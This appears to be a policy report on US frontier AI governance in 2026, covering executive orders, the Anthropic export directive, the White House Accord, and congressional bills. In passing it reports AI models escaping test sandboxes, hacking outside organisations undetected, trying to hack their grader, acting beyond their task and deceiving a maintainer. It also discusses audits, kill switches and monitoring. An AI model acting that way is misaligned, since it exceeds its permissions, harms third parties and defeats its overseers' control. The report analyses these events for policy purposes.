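Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but pulled back because he thought it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him beforehand (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft would have asked companies to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued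 that this would slow their products, and the final version, issued twelve days after the planned signing, allowed 30 days (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

### What the June order asked for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary process in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides this using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.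 Officials help to choose those partners.

The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to design the process within 60 days. They only had to consult NIST, and Trump did not mention CAISI, the government's main civilian body for testing frontier models.

Trump's order, unlike Biden's, required nothing of companies and dealt almost entirely with hacking. His threshold has one clear advantage over Biden's, because it is based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it. But the threshold is classified, so a company has to ask the NSA whether it has crossed it, whereas it can calculate its training compute itself.

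Trump also stated that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) worried instead that officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

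### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, to the public. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the administration feared that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and that people could use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

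Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a Commerce regulation lets officials tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a public rule. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order could cover Anthropic's foreign staff.

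Both grounds are open to challenge. The 2018 Act covers technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment, and no such process had publicly identified these models. Commerce had also generally treated using software over the internet as a service, not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged the authority "plausible" but the facts murky. The government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders could not compare the evidence with the legal test.

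Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, Reuters reported in The News' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). No public evidence connects the order with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the secrecy makes a connection hard to rule out.

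The block lasted only weeks. By late July Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, so Commerce must have lifted or relaxed the order by then.

### Could a company refuse a review?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. This is not formally correct, since the June order lets any developer decline a review, but a developer that declines now knows that Commerce may stop its model days after launch, when customers already depend on it. Ignoring an export order can lead to heavy fines and prison. Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement does not protect developers, because it limits only what officials can do under the section it appears in and leaves their powers under other laws unchanged.

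Companies adapted to the review process before it existed. At the end of June, Mayer Brown quoted a developer that called a limited release "the strongest path to broader availability" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that in late July it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary.

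The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, two days after the deadline. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished in September. It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a criminal could learn which attacks work. Those reasons don't apply to a list of the models tested, the time each review took or the number of releases officials delayed. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell which models were tested.

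In 2026 developers risked a refusal without knowing what to submit, which standard to meet or how to contest the decision. A licensing regime would specify all three, so Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) went slightly too far in concluding that the administration had moved to create exactly the licensing regime it had disclaimed.

Officials also influenced who else could test models. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Britain's institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. The administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, but had reversed that decision by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s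 testing of AI models* (2026). This explains the weeks of work that Narayan described to Parliament. It also weakens the British argument that avoiding a law protects access, since Britain lost access even though it had no such law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It came after a summer in which AI agents from several developers had hacked outside systems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

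- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others and makes sure problems get fixed.

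Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a committee of directors oversees the process. But Congress made outside audits of listed companies compulsory, and after the energy company Enron collapsed, it set up a board to inspect the auditors. The accord does not provide for inspecting auditors or penalizing a company that ignores a bad result. AI auditors also have far fewer accepted standards, though the companies promised to meet regularly and develop some.

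Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. Newsweek replied that morality was a poor way to regulate such a technology and not a word people associate with boardrooms, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). A company could still face a claim for misleading consumers if it advertised an audit it never had, but not if it openly left the accord.

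Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text slightly supports Amodei's view, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined a set of voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023, were not among the six signatories.

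### "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said Trump was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence".

The order did not make any model more capable or change the wording of any statute, so the committee that Congress created in the defence act for 2026 is still legally the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. But Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law, which would cause trouble because campaigners and legislators already use "superintelligence" in an older, much narrower sense, and some of them want to ban such systems. If the term also covered spam filters, a bill restricting superintelligence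 would need a long definition to specify which kind it covered, and voters could easily misunderstand it. A president who announces that super intelligence has arrived also makes it harder to warn people about systems that do not exist yet.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist whom Trump had appointed to run the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had appointed to head the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Trump promised that the Force would consult consumers,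 public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (Fortune, 2026).

The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes how the Force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, are following up on the accord. Michael is building a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", in which users get round a model's safeguards. The president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

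Its leaders nevertheless sounded like regulators. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, they warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility, Stan reported. They did not say what would happen to a company that reported late, though the June letter might make companies reluctant to risk it.

In December the Force added dates to the accord, which had contained none. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to do the following by 31 December:

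- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates are impressively early, since the companies will have hired auditors three months after the accord. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and the companies did not agree on a date for the audits to finish. They will also hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the early work may mostly be deciding what to measure. The deadline may change little for Anthropic, because METR already had inside access.

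### Why an intelligence chief?

There is a practical case for Clayton. Foreign spies want to steal frontier models, hackers want to use them, and the intelligence agencies know more about both threats than any civilian regulator. The NSA already runs the classified tests. Companies may also share embarrassing details more readily with officials who are used to keeping secrets. Clayton came from outside intelligence. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, during Trump's first term, so he is familiar with systems of auditors and board committees like the accord's.

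But Congress created his present office in 2004 to coordinate spy agencies, not to supervise American companies. Security officials will naturally ask whether a model helps an enemy, and may be less interested in whether it treats job applicants fairly or harms children. The subjects of the Force's planned report do not cover such harms.

The agencies testing the models also want to use them. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has reason both to report a model that finds unknown software flaws as a danger and to keep it for its own use. The public will rarely learn how officials weighed the two. Michael's conflict is more personal, because Anthropic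 is to report its failures through a system he built, and he wrote the memo calling the company a supply-chain risk.

Intelligence committees in Congress can question Clayton, but they do much of their work in closed session. Members of other committees, who would have to write an AI law, may see little of what the Force learns.

### Government by letter and accord

The strongest argument for the administration's method is its speed. Trump signed an order within two months of Anthropic's announcement, and officials finished the testing framework two months later. California took a year after Newsom's veto to enact a weaker law. Officials can also revise a voluntary framework as soon as a test becomes useless, and the companies know better than any legislator where their controls fail. If legislators had fixed a testing procedure in 2024, it would probably have missed much of what mattered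 in 2026.

The summer's hacks happened under controls that the same experts had designed, which weakens the argument from expertise. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. The accord, signed two weeks later, included independent audits but left the standards to the companies.

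The table shows how little of the system binds companies, and how much of it the government kept to itself.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it bind companies? | Did the government publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes |
| 12 June | Commerce letter to Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic only | No, when Anthropic complied |
| 3 August | Testing framework | No | Not by mid-September |
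| September | Request not to share models with Britain | No | Known from press reports |
| 29 September | White House Accord | "Morally" | Yes, on Truth Social |
| 3 December | Dates for auditors and controls | No | Yes, on X |

The only step that legally bound a company was a letter the public could not read. It relied on export powers that Congress approved in 2018, when no member could have had a model like Mythos in mind. Courts can rarely review such decisions, so a company that thinks the Commerce Department is wrong can do little except ask it for a licence. The June order was broad enough to turn off a product for every American user, although officials were worried about foreigners. A right to a quick hearing might have produced a narrower order within days.

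Safety advocates have as much reason to want a statute as the companies do. Trump could end the reviews at any time, as he revoked Biden's order, and the companies could leave the accord and face nothing worse than bad publicity. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, a few weeks after Democrats take control of Congress.

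## Congress and the warnings of autumn 2026

While the White House was governing AI through letters and accords, Congress came under more pressure to legislate than ever before. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies asked for slower development, and members of both parties proposed bills. The House left to campaign on 16 September without passing any of them, and the most promising talks in the Senate had stopped by the end of the month.

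### The summer's hacks and a resignation

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nineteen House Democrats described the cases in a letter to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, on 10 August (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had meant to test its model without internet access, but the model got out through an unknown security flaw, was reportedly active on the internet for days unnoticed, and attacked another company. Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations three times, and the company took months to detect it.

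The nineteen members asked for open hearings, rather than a law, at which the chief executives would answer questions under oath. Committees can usually arrange such hearings within weeks, but the House met for less than two weeks in August and September combined, according to Shutt (2026), in *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*.

In late July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece 2026).

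On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

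The posts that Huamani quotes contain no new incident or test result, so they are evidence of what one insider believed, not of what the models could do. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply was more telling because he still worked there and had more to lose by saying so.

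Coxon's resignation seems to have moved senators more than the hacks did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people close to talks on a Senate bill, the resignation was largely what had motivated them. That fits Schiff and Schiff's experiment, in which stories drew state legislators' attention at least as well as expert information did.

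### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been complaining since June that politics moved too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in "The Lord of the Rings" who needs a full day to greet another tree. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked the industry to slow down, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

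Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This assumes both that capabilities keep growing quickly and that companies fail to correct the faults. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
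- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He also explained why he had changed his mind since the 2023 pause letter. In his view, researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time, so slowing down to study it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

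Amodei's plan may not allow so long a delay. He wrote that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If the American lead is about that long, his rule allows a delay of only months.

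In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argued instead that America's real lead was in computing power for AI, of which it had about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly supplies the researchers as well as running the experiments, so a country with that much more of it could slow down and still stay ahead. He considered three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its chips in one project while American companies remained divided, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The second is a serious worry, given how many chips smugglers have already brought into China.

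The other companies responded within hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter of 2023, wrote "Dario is right". By 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman had endorsed pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators too, in a post reproduced in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three posts named a speed or a date, so the companies had agreed on a principle before anyone had worked out what they would have to give up to follow it.

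### The bills of September

Congress had several proposals to choose from that month.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate safety bill | Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) | Duty to prevent harm, power to block unsafe models, override of state AI laws | Talks at a standstill by the 29th |
| Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | National security, civil liberties and protections for workers | Sponsors pressed for a vote but had no date |
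| "Kill switch" bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Developers must build in a way to shut systems down | Announced for the 16th, with no date for a vote |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban, pause on advanced AI, new federal department | Unveiled on the 23rd, after the House had left |

None of them had become law by early December.

The Senate talks had the best chance of success. Thune, the majority leader, decides which bills reach the Senate floor, and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold reported that they were divided over how far it should go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

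The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Federal courts would also have had a role, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The Senate draft offered a bargain similar to the Obernolte–Trahan draft's, but the power to block a model went much further than the duties in that draft.

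By 16 September the window for passing anything before the elections was "essentially shut", Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September, the day Trump signed his accord with the companies, Cruz admitted that there was still no bipartisan agreement. The talks, which had momentum nineteen days earlier, had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the elections and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

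Sanders and Casar proposed something much more drastic, a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A narrow system for designing viruses might meet the second criterion without coming close to the first.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Inspectors could test for these much more easily, but some existing models already have at least one. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, tried to deceive a software maintainer in July. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but unless it sets a high threshold for each ability, the ban could cover products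 already in use.

Development of advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, which amounts to a licensing regime. The pause could be long. Biden's Commerce Department already existed, and it did not finish even a reporting rule in almost fifteen months. Looking beyond this Congress, Sanders also wanted presidential candidates to start talking about superintelligence "now", according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026).

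Kennedy's bill was simpler. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes it as requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar requirement. A switch would help only if somebody knew it was needed, and both companies had gone some time without noticing what their models were doing.

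Hawley could investigate without the party leaders' permission. He sent Altman a letter with 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's response, with answers due by 1 October. LaCasse reports that Hawley called the test and OpenAI's failure to act on its findings "reckless". The letter was closer to what the House members had wanted in August, though a company's lawyers can control written answers more easily than testimony under oath.

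California was moving faster. According to LaCasse, Newsom had recently signed two more laws. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. They partly fill the gap SB 53 left in outside verification, but slowly, with dates of January 2028 and January 2029.

### Why the leaders did not act

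House Republicans considered staying in Washington that autumn to work on the defence bill and other unfinished business, not AI (Wu, *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work*, 2 September 2026). On 11 September, a group of members drafted a letter urging Johnson to cancel the recess (Solender, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*, 2026). They wanted the House to stay until it had passed safeguards against what they called a "catastrophic risk" (Raw Story, *House members beg Mike Johnson to cancel lengthy recess*, 2026).

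Five days later, Johnson sent members home for seven weeks. They left a day earlier than planned, which prevented the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie from forcing a vote on impeaching Pete Hegseth. Even the Democrats complained mostly about issues other than AI. In the remarks that Shutt quotes, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, attacked the Republicans over grocery prices, health care and the war in Iran but did not mention AI.

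Johnson gave two reasons that are hard to reconcile. He said that a bipartisan task force's report of December 2024 had prepared Congress well, "and we're right there where we need to be". Moments later he said that nobody in Congress knew what a law should look like, because they lacked the latest information from the laboratories. Lack of information does make it hard to write good rules, as Collingridge described. But the House can require company executives to testify, and a request for such hearings had been on Johnson's desk for five weeks. He suggested instead that the companies "self-police".

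President Trump's opposition probably mattered more. He rejected a slowdown while visiting Ireland, and on 14 September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Grech (2026), *Dario Is Right*. At the United Nations a week later, he spoke of a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. With an election weeks away, most Republicans had little reason to defy him over a bill he could veto. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of consensus to his opposition.

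Trump accepted some forms of oversight. He signed the accord two weeks later, and during Xi Jinping's visit in September his government took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He objected mainly to binding rules and to slowing down.

Congress can act fast in a crisis, as ABC News pointed out, and did so during the financial crisis and the pandemic. In September 2008 the House voted down a rescue for the banks, the stock market plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. But the president had asked for the rescue, and voters could see the damage in their savings. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". The hacks of 2026 hurt nobody and cost little, as Amodei himself acknowledged.

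Kingdon's account of policy windows explains only part of the failure. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill ready when public attention peaked, and on 15 September Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Having a bill ready did not help while neither the leaders who controlled the timetable nor the president, who would have to sign the bill, wanted a vote.

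### Was the call a bid for regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made this charge on the evening Amodei's essay came out. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

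Critics on the left had similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the pace of all developers could preserve its lead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

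The exemption fits the charge better than any other part of the plan. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, because such agreements usually raise prices, and an agreement to train weaker models would look much the same. It would also save each company a great deal of money on chips. Congress could avoid most of this danger by having a public authority set any limit, so the companies would have nothing to negotiate among themselves.

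The charge does not fit embedded evaluators well. The duty would apply to frontier companies, so it would not burden an ordinary start-up, and it would expose Anthropic's own failures to outsiders. The companies also kept this promise. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

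Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. This shows that voluntary evaluation is weak, and gives Congress a reason to make it compulsory, as Amodei had asked governments to do.

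The companies did less well by Sacks's own test. METR found in its October assessment that Anthropic was speeding up, and by the end of November both companies had released stronger models. They may still have acted in good faith. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and either company could have been moving more slowly than it otherwise would have, though outsiders have no way to measure that. Altman did make one visible sacrifice when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic went ahead with its own plans.

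The companies' requests to legislators were also mixed. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, although it had opposed both of California's main bills. In October a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating became public, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing, as well as "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits would restrain Anthropic in the area where it seems to be gaining most. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

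In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A reader who doubts this will find the whole plan too mild, whatever the motives behind it.

The companies probably both feared their technology and wanted rules that suited them. If so, legislators had good reason to distrust the companies' drafts and write their own. Self-regulation, which Johnson preferred, gave the companies more control over their rules than a captured regulator would have given them.

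### The November elections

Americans had been telling pollsters for some time that they wanted caution. In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose the rules by 80% to 9%. This question is better than most because it includes a downside of safety rules, but it leaves out the downside Trump talked about most, losing to China.

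Later that year, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Because the figure combines both groups, Amodei and Sanders could each cite it as support. Neither poll measured whether AI would change anyone's vote.

Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI rules, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were therefore funding opposing groups months before Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. This makes it less likely that the two companies had long planned a joint scheme to capture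 regulators.

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). These issues are closer to everyday life than the loss of control that Coxon and Amodei had warned about.

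The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results are weak evidence of the groups' influence, because in an election this lopsided a group's success depends heavily on which party's candidates it backed. The results may still change how legislators behave, since a member who saw industry money fail will be less afraid of it.

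House Democrats had begun planning a select committee on AI before the vote, and Jeffries was reportedly open to the idea. The committee would have the power to compel testimony, which the nineteen members had wanted in August. Its main supporters, Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, first have to persuade Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who may not want to share jurisdiction. The new committee could hold hearings without Trump's consent, but a law would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

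## Three frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026

By the first week of December 2026, a month before the new Democratic majorities were due to take office, members of Congress had put forward three detailed bills on frontier models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders test developers' most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

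The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Obernolte and Trahan introduced its first version on 23 July, with four co-sponsors from both parties, seven weeks after publishing the long draft they took it from, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version would still have overridden state laws on frontier AI. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had motivated her to do so. In November Trahan revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not sponsored the new version, though the two are still talking.

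The SAFE AI Act comes from two House Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The next day Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

### How the bills differ

The table also includes the draft that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico published in October.

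| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER, revised | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government staff inside the company | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent evaluators, who certify themselves |
| What release requires | Meeting federal safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal standard | No approval and no federal standard |
| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary, if it seems unacceptably dangerous | The regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce; in the July version, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
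| Stronger state laws on frontier AI | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force | Overridden |

All of these proposals target a small number of companies. As it stood in July, the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California uses, including operations used for any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The Act applied to a developer as soon as it began training such a model.

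SAFE goes furthest in addressing the aftermath of a violation or an accident. Its sponsors promise civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a company in Hugging Face's position would usually have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The draft's rule could spare victims from having to prove this and give developers a direct financial reason to contain their agents. It would do less to prevent the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage.

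### One model under three laws

Suppose a company finishes training a model using 3 × 10^26 operations in March 2030, when any of these laws could be fully in force. It wants its own researchers to start using the model immediately and plans to sell it in June. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and the company has built filters that stop most attempts to misuse it.

Under SAFE, government evaluators working inside the company would test the model before the researchers could use it. If it failed a federal standard, for example on staying within its test environment, the company would have to fix the problem first. The evaluators would test it again before the sale, and the Commerce secretary could block the June release if the filters fell short.

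Under MONITOR, an independent organisation would examine the model, and the regulator would then decide whether to approve it. If the regulator had not decided by June, the company would have to wait to release the model. Hashim and colleagues describe this approval as a condition of release, so it would not by itself stop the company from using the model for AI research in March, when the danger that worries Kokotajlo and Christiano would begin.

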